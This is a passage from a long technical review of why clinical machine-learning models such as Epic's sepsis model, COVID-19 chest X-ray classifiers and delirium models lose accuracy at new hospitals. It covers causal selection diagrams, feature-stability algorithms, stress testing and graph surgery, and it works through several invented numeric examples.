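The way an outcome is defined can also make it depend on treatment policy. The Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers, for example, counted intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes. Wong and colleagues defined a suspected infection as one for which staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a hospital that orders these more readily can record more sepsis. Removing antibiotics from a model's features would not fix this, because the label would still depend on who gets antibiotics.

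#### The second version

Epic released the new version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and ran the old version on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

We can't tell from the improvement what was wrong with the old version, because several things changed at once. Epic replaced logistic regression with a large set of decision trees, and each health system fine-tuned the new model on its own past patients. The new model also uses treatment data, since Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among its inputs.

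Even after local fine-tuning, sites needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Patient mix probably explains much of the difference in AUROC between sites. The two highest values, 0.90 and 0.92, came from Emory and from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the median visit lasted about five hours. At Michigan, where the AUROC was 0.82, the median visit lasted almost a day. Patients who go home within hours are usually easy to rank below patients with sepsis, so including many of them raises the AUROC.

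Dutta and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits, 68% of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Differences in patient mix also fit the results for the first version. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

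Both teams also checked whether the new version was only detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). This lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff.

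That fall could mean that the model relied on doctors' suspicions, but this isn't clear. The same restriction raised another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that it also changed which patients were compared. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, a cutoff at the lactate order made a difference of at most 0.02.

### COVID-19 and pneumonia on chest X-rays

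The best-documented failures involve images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks in the same way to find out what such models had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*).

Their first dataset was built like those in the earlier papers. It combined 408 images of patients with COVID-19 from an online collection, much of it taken from scientific publications, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one American hospital. In such data, anything that distinguishes the two sources also distinguishes patients with COVID-19 from those without it. A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive images from a regional group of hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital.

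Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset. This was more surprising, because the Spanish images came from one region and one research team.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the neural network wasn't to blame. They also tested whether the gap came from different definitions of a positive case. Images in publications usually show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when a patient's lungs are clear. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

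DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features the models used. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of an image, as if the patient had been in a different position, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

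These experiments are stronger evidence than a drop in performance alone, because they change one suspected cause and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They point to how staff took and labelled the images and how researchers combined them, but they don't show an effect of drugs, tests or ward assignments.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can pass an external validation by relying on a shortcut, because the validation catches only shortcuts that stop working at the new hospital. Body position, for example, differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on it would keep some of its performance when moved from one to the other.

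Researchers had seen a related problem in pneumonia models. A model trained on several hospitals' data can easily infer which hospital a patient came from and use this for prediction, as Lasko and colleagues note, citing a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. Suppose half of the images come from a hospital where 30% show pneumonia and half from one where 2% do. A model that recognised the hospital and ignored the lungs would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data, but 0.5 at either hospital alone or at a third one.

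Another well-known pneumonia model, CheXNet, initially had a different flaw. Its developers split their data by image rather than by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. Lasko and colleagues report that the model still failed at other sites after the developers corrected this, so the overlap was not the only problem.

### Delirium models, and the typical loss

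Some models lose little accuracy at a new hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study of a model that uses clinicians' notes and other data to predict delirium, an acute state of confusion common among older hospital patients. The model's AUROC was 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where its developers trained it, and 0.91 at Mount Sinai Morningside, where it ran live without retraining. Patients at the two hospitals differed in age, ethnicity, reasons for admission and rates of dementia.

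This is a good result, particularly for a model that reads notes, since the wording of notes can vary between hospitals. But both hospitals belong to the same health system and may share forms, training and some staff habits. The study shows that the model can work on different patients, but it is weaker evidence that the model could work under very different practice.

Using the model also changed practice. After it went live at Morningside, the average monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9% to 20%. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* links the model's introduction at the original hospital to a fourfold rise in detection and to lower daily doses of benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The two hospitals' records from after deployment therefore reflect different diagnostic and treatment habits from their earlier records, and a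 model that moved well between two hospitals might still do worse at one of them a few years later.

Other delirium models have lost more. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care*, a review, describes an intensive care model whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an external dataset. *Enhancing Delirium Prediction and Prevention in Elderly Patients Through Machine Learning-Based Analysis* cites similar median AUROCs for the field, about 0.85 on test data and 0.75 on external validation. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review of 29 studies, found that more complex models did not consistently perform better or transfer better to new settings.

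Losses vary widely. The median loss was about 0.02 between large hospitals in the eICU programme and about 0.10 for delirium models. In Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model scored 0.13 to 0.20 below its developer's figures, partly because the test was different. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four intensive care databases in which internal validation overestimated external performance, and a sepsis study that found losses across three databases.

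### Errors by researchers and differences between hospitals

Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of these failures into two groups. The first, experimental sources, consists of problems that the people who build and test the model can control: overfitting, information leaks, mismatched definitions and asking the wrong question, as in the pneumonia and asthma case.

Inherent sources are real differences in how the data arise. For example, the causes of a disease can be more common in some places than in others. Heart muscle dies the same way everywhere when its blood supply stops, but diet, genes and medication vary from place to place, and so does the number of heart attacks. Hospitals can also have different proportions of easy and difficult forms of a disease, so a model can do better at a new hospital than at its original one.

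Lasko and colleagues call the other inherent source "site-specific processes", meaning how staff measure something, which things they measure and when. This category covers treatment policy but also scanners, laboratory methods and billing rules, so evidence for a site-specific process is not necessarily evidence for a treatment policy.

Lasko and colleagues describe a model for eye disease that lost accuracy when the equipment changed. Its error rate in deciding which patients needed a specialist was 5.5% on the original type of retinal scanner and 46% on another. The model had two parts, one that turned the raw scan into a map of the eye's tissues and one that made the decision from that map. Retraining only the first part for the new scanner brought the error rate down to 3%. Since the second part was unchanged, this showed that the errors came from the different appearance of the scans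 and that the relationship between tissue and disease had held.

Other cases don't fit neatly into one group. The COVID-19 failure is experimental because the researchers chose to combine positive and negative X-rays from different sources. It closely resembles one of Lasko and colleagues' examples of a leak, in which researchers collect positive and negative cases separately and number the patients in order, so the model predicts the disease from the patient number. But the hospitals really did use different markers and positioning, and DeGrave and colleagues found the same kind of failure with the more carefully matched Spanish data.

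The use of antibiotics as an input to the first Epic model is similarly ambiguous. Antibiotics are a leak if the model is supposed to give a warning before doctors suspect sepsis, but they also reflect local treatment policy. Removing them to fix the leak would also remove one way that policy influences the predictions, though other inputs could still partly reflect it.

Lasko and colleagues' view that inherent differences between hospitals cause many failures is reasonable, but these validations don't establish it. The eICU study, the first Epic model and the COVID-19 models each have a plausible experimental explanation for at least part of the lost accuracy.

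### Splitting a loss into patient mix and changed relationships

A model can do worse at a new hospital because more of the patients there are of the kinds it always predicted poorly, or because its predictions have become less accurate for the same kind of patient. To separate the two causes, analysts can calculate how the model would have performed at its original hospital with the new hospital's patient mix.

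Let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of patients with features x at the original and new hospitals, and let e_P(x) and e_Q(x) be the model's average error for those patients. The increase in the overall error is then

Σ_x [Q(x) − P(x)] × e_P(x) + Σ_x Q(x) × [e_Q(x) − e_P(x)]

The first sum is the part due to patient mix, and the second is the part due to changes in how the features relate to the outcome.

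Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at its original hospital, where 80% of patients are younger. Its overall error rate is 14%. At a new hospital, half of the patients are younger, and the model is wrong for 12% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. Its overall error rate there is 26%. With the new patient mix but the original error rates for each age group, the overall rate would be 20%. So 6 of the 12 extra percentage points come from patient mix and 6 from changed relationships.

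The split depends somewhat on which change is applied first. If the error rates change first and the patient mix second, the overall error rises from 14% to 17.6% and then to 26%, so changed relationships account for 3.6 points and patient mix for 8.4. Averaging over the two orders gives 4.8 points for changed relationships and 7.2 for patient mix.

When patient records have many features, analysts can't list every kind of patient. Instead, they can train a second model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, then use it to reweight the original patients to resemble the new ones. This works only if the original hospital had some patients of each kind seen at the new one.

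#### Why the split doesn't isolate practice

It isn't safe to read "patient mix" as differences between patients or "changed relationships" as differences in practice. In the made-up lung cancer example, the two hospitals have identical patients and differ only in which of them get aspirin. The Brier score measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). The first hospital's model scores 0.080 at that hospital and 0.091 at the second. Reweighting the first hospital's patients to match the features of the second's gives a score of 0.082.

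The split therefore attributes about a sixth of the loss to patient mix, even though the patients are the same. The prescribing policy changes how many patients have each combination of aspirin and pain, and the calculation counts that as a change in patient mix.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the new hospital's patients differ in something unrecorded, such as smoking, the calculation counts the difference as a changed relationship, even if both hospitals treat patients the same way.

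The mortality and sepsis validations don't report such a split, but some of their results offer a rough substitute. Dutta and colleagues' data show how much a change in patient mix can affect performance, with the same model at the same hospitals scoring 0.89 on one mix and 0.75 on another. Singh and colleagues took a more general approach and compared the total difference between two hospitals' data with the loss in performance. The correlation was low, which makes sense if many differences between hospitals don't affect the predictions.

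### Is treatment policy to blame?

To find out whether treatment policy itself has changed, analysts have to examine the mechanisms one at a time. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this with a causal graph in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that the variable's direct causes had the same distribution at both sites, then tested whether the variable itself still differed. If it did, they concluded that its mechanism had changed.

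They applied the method to a hospital in Boston, treating its general intensive care units (17,641 patients) as the training site and two cardiac units (10,442 patients) as the new site. Their model predicted which patients would stay longer than three days, and they mainly wanted to know whether it was equally accurate for different groups. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 percentage point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units.

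Patients in the cardiac units were older, more often male and more likely to have certain existing conditions. After Schrouff and colleagues adjusted for these differences, treatments still differed between the units. Once they adjusted for treatments as well, they found no significant difference in vital signs, laboratory results or how often patients stayed longer than three days.

A difference in treatment policy would produce this pattern, with one mechanism changing while the biology stays the same. But the data didn't include the reason for admission. A patient recovering from heart surgery needs different drugs from one with pneumonia, even if they are the same age and have the same medical history. So the doctors in both units might have followed the same policy, even though P(treatment | recorded condition) changed. That change is enough to cause trouble for a model that uses only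 the recorded condition.

The tests also have limited power. They compare averages, so they can miss other changes, and a nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a mechanism is stable. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using them to find possible problems, not to certify safety. The tests don't measure how much each changed mechanism contributed to the loss in performance.

Their second application shows how many things can change together. The accuracy of a model for skin conditions, trained on American patients, differed between age groups by about 1 percentage point in the American data and 13 points in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had different conditions, and the images differed even after adjustment for age, sex and diagnosis. For example, older women with one common type of skin growth had a median of five photographs each in Colombia, versus three in the American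 data.

The table sorts the main cases by the cause with the best evidence.

| Case | Cause with the best evidence | Role of treatment policy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues | Image markings, positioning and the way researchers combined the data | None shown |
| Retinal scans, Lasko and colleagues | A different type of scanner | None shown |
| Three sepsis definitions, Dutta and colleagues | The label | Can affect the label, but was the same in each comparison |
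| First Epic model in Michigan, Michigan Medicine | A stricter test, with a different definition and no late alerts | Plausible through antibiotics, but not measured |
| Mortality models, Singh and colleagues | Unclear; small samples and different patients are both likely | Cannot tell |
| General and cardiac units, Schrouff and colleagues | Different treatments for patients with similar records | Possible, but the reason for admission could explain it |

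The clearest evidence from real data that differences in practice affect accuracy still comes from the sepsis model that was moved between two emergency departments with different rates of test ordering, and its measured loss in accuracy was small. Most of the large, well-documented losses have other explanations, or too many possible explanations to single out practice.

That is partly because of the data researchers have collected. The eICU models used no treatments as features, so the study could not have directly detected a model's reliance on a prescribing habit. To test for it, researchers would need to know when each treatment was given and the patient's condition just before it, at several hospitals whose policies are known to differ. They could then compare how the hospitals treat similar patients and check whether the model's errors are concentrated among patients the hospitals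 treat differently.

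## Can unsafe features be found before a model is deployed?

Analysts can look for unsafe features without waiting for an external validation to reveal a failure. They can list what might differ between hospitals, then use a causal graph to work out which features those differences would make unreliable. This requires no data from the new hospital, but it requires a good deal of knowledge about how hospital records are created.

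### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show how to add such differences to a causal graph. They start from a graph that two populations share. Wherever the populations might differ in how a variable arises, they add a square "selection node" with an arrow to that variable. The difference may lie in the mechanism itself or in unrecorded background factors that affect the variable. Moving from one population to the other then means changing only the values of the selection nodes.

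Their own problem was how to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to people in New York. Suppose the two cities differ in language proficiency. Proficiency doesn't change how people respond to the treatment, but it reflects age, which does, and neither city's data include age. The trial's result needs adjusting if New Yorkers are older, but not if they are the same age and learn the language earlier. Both explanations fit the same data, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to decide whether to attach the selection node to age or to proficiency.

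An analyst who leaves a selection node off a variable is also making an assumption, that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. Attaching a selection node to every variable would avoid this assumption, but the analyst could not then carry any finding from one population to the other.

### Testing a set of features

Subbaswamy and colleagues use selection diagrams to check prediction models. Let T be the target, Z the features in the model and S the selection nodes. The model is stable if

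P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S)

In other words, once we know a patient's features Z, knowing the hospital adds no information about the target. This holds if conditioning on Z leaves no open path in the graph between any selection node and the target. An analyst can check this by hand before anyone trains a model.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) illustrates the idea with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its graph, the hospital department influences both the probability of pneumonia and the style of the image, meaning its text, orientation and colouring. Pneumonia and style both affect the X-ray. Each department has its own equipment and protocols, so the mechanism P(style | department) may change, and style would get a selection node. The paper marks unstable arrows instead of adding nodes, but the check is much the same.

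If the department isn't in the record, no useful model is stable. Style is a collider, because the department and the selection node both point to it. Giving style to the model therefore opens the path

selection node → style ← department → pneumonia

The X-ray is an effect of style, so using the X-ray opens the same path. All that remains is the overall rate of pneumonia.

Recording the department changes this, as the table shows.

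| Features in the model | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Yes | Nothing opens a path from the selection node |
| Department and style | Yes | Department blocks the path through style |
| Department and X-ray | No | The X-ray is a collider between style and pneumonia |
| Department, style and X-ray | Yes | Department blocks one path and style blocks the other |

The third row is easy to get wrong because dropping style can make the model unstable, even though style is the variable with the unstable mechanism. The correct interpretation of an X-ray depends on its style, and if the model has to infer the style from the department, its predictions depend on that department's habits. Stability is therefore a property of a set of features, and it makes little sense to call a single feature safe without saying what else is in the model.

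The good result in the last row also depends on the graph's arrow from department to pneumonia. In a real hospital, the arrow may run the other way, because staff may send patients to a department when they suspect pneumonia. If hospitals also differ in how they assign patients, the department needs its own selection node and becomes a collider between the assignment policy and pneumonia. Including the department then makes the model unstable, and leaving it out reopens the path through style, so only the empty set of features would pass.

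The aspirin graph has the same shape as the X-ray graph, with smoking in place of the department, aspirin in place of style, and chest pain in place of the X-ray. Smoking isn't in the record, so again only the empty set passes.

If a selection node points at the target itself, the overall risk may differ between hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that no set of features is then stable, not even the empty set. Label shift is one example, and correcting for it requires information about the new hospital.

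### Removing features step by step

Checking every set of features by hand quickly becomes impractical, since 20 features have about a million subsets. Subbaswamy and Saria give an algorithm that arrives at a stable set directly:

1. Put every recorded feature in the model.
2. Look at each open path that runs from the target to a feature along a single arrow. If the path is unstable, drop the feature at its end.
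3. Do the same for paths of two arrows, then three, and so on up to the longest possible path, conditioning only on the features still in the model.

A path is unstable here if it passes through an unrecorded common cause whose mechanisms may differ between sites, or through a selection process, such as the local clinic keeping some patients out of the hospital's data.

They apply it to a larger version of their meningitis example, which adds age and places heart disease between smoking and beta blockers. Heart disease also affects blood pressure. Smoking is still unrecorded, and its link with heart disease varies between sites.

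No path of one arrow is unstable. At two arrows, the algorithm reaches heart disease through meningitis ← smoking → heart disease and drops heart disease from the model. The model no longer conditions on heart disease, so that path now continues to beta blockers and blood pressure. Both are three arrows from meningitis, and the algorithm drops them in the next round, leaving only age.

The example also shows why the algorithm checks unstable paths from shortest to longest. Dropping a feature can open new paths that run through that feature. Subbaswamy and Saria prove that any unstable path opened this way is longer than the one the algorithm has just checked, so a later round will find it. When the algorithm finishes, no feature in the model has an open unstable path to the target.

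That guarantee holds only if the graph is right, and it doesn't cover how well the remaining features predict. A model that screens for meningitis by age alone would be of little use. The algorithm can only keep or drop a whole feature, so it has to discard the stable medical evidence in blood pressure along with the unstable association.

The algorithm can also drop more features than it needs to. A feature may be unsafe only because the model also conditions on a collider, which a later round may remove. Subbaswamy and Saria therefore recheck the dropped features afterwards and restore any that no longer have an open unstable path.

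A more basic limitation is that the graph gives only a yes-or-no answer. Two hospitals with slightly different aspirin policies fail the test just as two with opposite policies do, although the prediction errors are far smaller. Deciding whether a feature is worth the risk requires an estimate of how large those errors would be.

### Stress testing a finished model

The study of two emergency departments with different rates of test ordering mainly demonstrated a way to estimate that damage. Subbaswamy and colleagues take a finished model and a test dataset from one hospital, and estimate how badly the model could perform if one specified mechanism changed.

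The analyst chooses which variables to hold fixed (F) and which may change (M). The rest of the data (R) follow from these:

P(F) × P(M | F) × P(R | M, F)

Only the middle factor changes. To study test ordering, F would be demographics and whether the patient has sepsis, and M would be which tests the doctor ordered. The analyst chooses a proportion p, and the method selects that proportion of patients from each group defined by F, taking those for whom the model does worst. The selected patients therefore have the same age distribution and rate of sepsis as the full dataset, but differ in which tests their doctors ordered.

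Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis, and the model makes these errors:

| Patients | Share tested | Error rate if tested | Error rate if untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Without sepsis | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The error rate is 7.2% across all patients and 11.7% in the worst half. Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the worst half includes all 40 untested patients and 10 of the tested ones, and the error rate among these 50 is 34%. Of every 100 patients without sepsis, it includes all 20 tested patients and 30 of the untested ones, and the error rate among these 50 is 9.2%. The worst half therefore resembles a hospital that tests 20% of patients with sepsis and 40% of those without.

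In symbols, let μ(M, F) be the model's average error for patients with given values of M and F, and let h(M, F), between 0 and 1, be the share of those patients to select. The worst-case error is the largest possible value of

E[h(M, F) × μ(M, F)] / p, subject to E[h(M, F) | F] = p

With many variables, analysts can't tabulate μ, so they train a second model to estimate it. A third model estimates, for each value of F, the cut-off that separates the worst fraction p from the rest. Errors in these two models could bias the result, so Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction based on the original model's actual errors on the selected patients.

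Specifying which mechanism can change affects the answer. When all the features could vary freely, the worst-case patients had a very different age distribution from the real ones, but when only test ordering could vary, the age distribution stayed the same. A hospital considering a change in its testing rules would want the figure calculated with only test ordering varying.

#### The sepsis experiment

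Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with 17 features from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. They ran the stress test on 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital, where the test-ordering rate was 11%. As they made p smaller, accuracy fell and the share of selected patients with a test rose. At p = 0.39, the share was 23%, the same as at the second hospital. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that value of p and well inside its 95% confidence interval.

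This is encouraging because the estimate used no data on how the model performed at the second hospital. But it is one comparison between two hospitals in one network. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital (2.8%) than at the first (2.1%), and the stress test held the rate fixed. A model that misses many sepsis cases loses accuracy when sepsis is more common, so differences in test ordering may not explain the whole drop.

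The same procedure can compare models. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained another random forest to be stable under changes in test ordering. Its advantage over the ordinary model grew as p fell, but was statistically significant only when p was 0.1 or less. The ordinary model also beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score for detecting deterioration, at every value of p, and the researchers took this as a sign that it was safe relative to standard care. That conclusion seems too generous, since accuracy is a poor guide when sepsis is so rare.

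#### How large a change to test for

A stress test can change how often situations occur in the data, but it can't add new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that don't happen in an emergency department. Estimates for small values of p are also noisy because they are based on few patients. The second model may also smooth over a rare group with very high errors, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

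Choosing p is even harder. In the made-up example, the worst fifth consists entirely of untested patients with sepsis and tested patients without it, and the error rate is 22%. This group is unrealistic, because no hospital would test everyone except the patients with sepsis. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* reports the same problem at the same proportion in its own simple example.

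That paper suggests describing the change directly instead. If σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the new ordering policy is

P(test | age, disease) = σ(η(age, disease) + δ)

where η is the log-odds of a test under the current policy and δ is the change, which may differ between sick and healthy patients. The paper's simulated cut in testing, from 73% to 27% of ill patients, corresponds to a δ of about −2. The analyst sets a limit on δ, and the method searches within it for the policy that does the most harm.

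To estimate the error under a new policy, the method reweights existing patients. In this case, each tested ill patient would count for 0.27 / 0.73, or about 0.37 of a patient, and each untested ill patient for about 2.7. Large weights make the estimate unreliable, so the paper also gives an approximation that avoids them when the policy change is small. A limit on δ is easier to discuss with clinicians than a value of p, since they can say whether a hospital might plausibly test half as many patients. The limit is still a judgment, and a low estimated loss is reassuring only for changes within it.

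### If the graph is wrong

All of these methods rely on a causal graph that someone has to draw, and nobody knows the true graph of a hospital. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because the analyst has to know both how each variable arises and whether it arises in the same way elsewhere. They argue that anyone who transfers a finding has to make such assumptions anyway. That is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be wrong.

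In practice, researchers keep their graphs small. Subbaswamy and Saria worked with a clinical expert on a sepsis graph that covers only one blood measurement, the INR, which indicates how slowly blood clots. In the graph, the causes of the INR are sepsis, age, seven chronic conditions such as liver disease, and five kinds of treatment, including aspirin and plasma transfusions. A full graph would also need the many other measurements that sepsis affects, each with its own treatments.

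Butler and colleagues group the possible differences by source, which gives analysts something like a checklist for deciding where selection nodes belong. Populations can differ in age, deprivation or severity of disease. Hospitals can differ in whom they admit, how they treat people and how they take measurements. For example, one clinic may weigh its patients while another asks them their weight. Definitions can also differ. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

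Some of the resulting arrows are not obvious. For instance, Butler and colleagues draw an arrow from screening policy to weight loss, which looks like a purely biological effect of lung cancer. They do so because a health service that widens its screening programme finds some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight.

They place this step inside a longer process. A team first decides what to predict and where the model will run, then draws the graph, checks whether enough stable information remains, and chooses a method. They expect teams to revise earlier steps, and they acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Some differences, such as professional norms and how a ward organises its work, may not fit into a graph.

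#### What a missing arrow costs

An unnecessary arrow or selection node may lead the analyst to discard a useful feature, but a missing one may lead them to approve an unsafe model. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) compares missing selection nodes to missing arrows because both are assumptions that allow a conclusion the data alone could not support.

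In the dementia example, Butler and colleagues recommend dropping donepezil and predicting from a biomarker, p-tau217, which indicates the amyloid deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. In their graph, brain degeneration also causes the biomarker and the drug does not affect it, so the biomarker alone passes the stability test. If the drug did affect the biomarker, the biomarker would be an effect of a collider, and the model would depend on the prescribing policy.

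The two clinics from the earlier example show how much this matters. Suppose their patients and prescribing habits are unchanged, and the biomarker is positive in 90% of untreated patients with advanced degeneration and 20% of other untreated patients. Suppose also that the drug halves both figures (an invented effect). A patient with a positive result then has a 38% risk of severe dementia at the first clinic and a 44% risk at the second. With a negative result, the risk is 19% at both.

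The missing arrow makes the model unstable, but its error is at most 6 percentage points. A model based on the drug alone was wrong by 31 points for the second clinic's patients on donepezil. The only model that passes the test on the corrected graph predicts a 24% risk for every patient. Most doctors would presumably prefer the model that uses the biomarker.

Stress tests can go wrong in the same way. A change in P(M | F) represents a change in policy only if F includes whatever influences the policy. In the sepsis experiment, Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed that test orders depend only on demographics and sepsis, but doctors also look at vital signs. Suppose half of the patients with sepsis have a fast heart rate, and doctors test 80% of those but only 20% of the others. Among the untested patients with sepsis, 80% have a normal heart rate. A stress test that selects untested patients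 would therefore also select patients who look well. It would probably overstate the harm, because a real cut in testing wouldn't change patients' heart rates.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* points out that an analyst can run a stress test without knowing the causal structure, but may not be able to interpret the result. In its example, ignoring the effect of age on test orders produces a shift in which a new laboratory policy changes the patients' ages.

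#### Trying several graphs

Several of these papers suggest, as a fallback, using algorithms that infer parts of a causal graph from data. The algorithms usually narrow the graph down to a group that fit the data equally well, so Subbaswamy and colleagues propose checking how the answer varies across the group. An inferred graph can also leave the important link unresolved, as Singh and colleagues' graph did with the link between hospital and urine output.

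When experts disagree about the graph, analysts can still run the stability test on each version and look for a set of features that passes on all of them. The same complete set has to pass every time, because a feature that is safe in one combination may be unsafe in another. If no useful set passes on every graph, analysts can estimate the error under each disputed arrow, as in the biomarker calculation.

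Butler and colleagues would consider keeping donepezil as a feature if a stress test suggests that a different prescribing policy would reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. If the likely loss is large, they would leave the drug out. They admit that it is hard to know in advance which case applies.

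## Can a model use treatment data without learning the treatment policy?

In the lung cancer example, aspirin relieves chest pain, so pain in a patient who takes it is stronger evidence of cancer than pain in a patient who doesn't. Aspirin use is also a clue to whether the patient smokes, but how it relates to smoking depends on each hospital's prescribing policy.

Removing aspirin from the model discards information about the drug's effects, and the prescribing policy still influences the predictions through chest pain. Two methods, both starting from a causal graph, are meant to keep that information and remove only the policy. Graph surgery deletes the prescribing mechanism from the distribution that the model learns. Counterfactual normalization corrects the measurement for the effect of the treatment.

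### Deleting the prescribing policy

In causal inference, do(A) means that someone sets A from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. In a causal graph, this deletes every arrow into A and keeps the arrows out of it. In the joint distribution, it deletes the factor that generates A. The aspirin example had the distribution

P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A)

where K is smoking, T is lung cancer, A is aspirin and C is chest pain. Under do(A), the prescribing policy P(A | K) disappears. Smoking isn't in the record, so we sum over it:

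P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ_K P(K) × P(T | K) × P(C | T, A) = P(T) × P(C | T, A)

Dividing by the total for patients with and without cancer gives the prediction:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A)

Subbaswamy and colleagues set A for each patient to the value already in the record, so nobody's treatment changes, but the model uses that value differently. In the ordinary prediction P(T | C, A), aspirin use is evidence that the patient smokes. Under do(A), smoking no longer influences who gets aspirin, so aspirin use matters only for interpreting the chest pain.

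Hospital 1's records are enough to estimate both remaining factors. The overall risk of cancer is 11%, and among patients on aspirin, pain affects 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without. For a patient on aspirin who has pain, the products are 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.044 for cancer and 0.89 × 0.05 = 0.0445 for no cancer, so the risk of cancer is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.0445), or about 50%. For a patient with pain who doesn't take aspirin, the risk is 33%. Hospital 2's records would give the same answers.

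| Patient | True risk at hospital 1 | True risk at hospital 2 | Graph surgery at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and pain | 61% | 32% | 50% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 19% | 44% | 33% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 11% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The same approach works for test orders. In Sontag's sepsis graph, the correct prediction included the ordering policy P(O | D, S), and surgery deletes that factor. One way to delete it is to weight each training patient by 1 / P(O | D, S), using the probability of the ordering decision actually made for that patient.

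The simulated hospital tested 73% of ill patients and 27% of healthy ones, so an untested ill patient would get a weight of 1 / 0.27, or 3.7, and an untested healthy patient a weight of 1 / 0.73, or 1.4. After weighting, untested patients are as likely to be ill as anyone else, so the model gives them the overall risk of 50%, while the ordinary model gave them 27%. When the hospital cut back its testing, their true risk rose to 43%.

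### The price of one answer for every hospital

Graph surgery's predictions differ from the true risk at both hospitals. The table below shows the mean squared distance between each model's predictions and the true risk at each hospital.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and pain, trained at hospital 1 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| Pain alone, trained at hospital 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0026 |
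| Graph surgery | 0.0037 | 0.0035 |
| No features | 0.0177 | 0.0217 |

Surgery loses some accuracy at hospital 1 but prevents most of the loss at hospital 2. It also performs far better than the model with no features, which is the only stable option if we can only remove features. At hospital 2, the model with no features is even worse than the unstable model from hospital 1.

At hospital 2, the model that uses only pain comes slightly closer to the true risks than surgery does, but this is luck. If the same kind of model is trained at hospital 2 and moved to hospital 1, its distance from the true risks is 0.0104, almost three times that of surgery.

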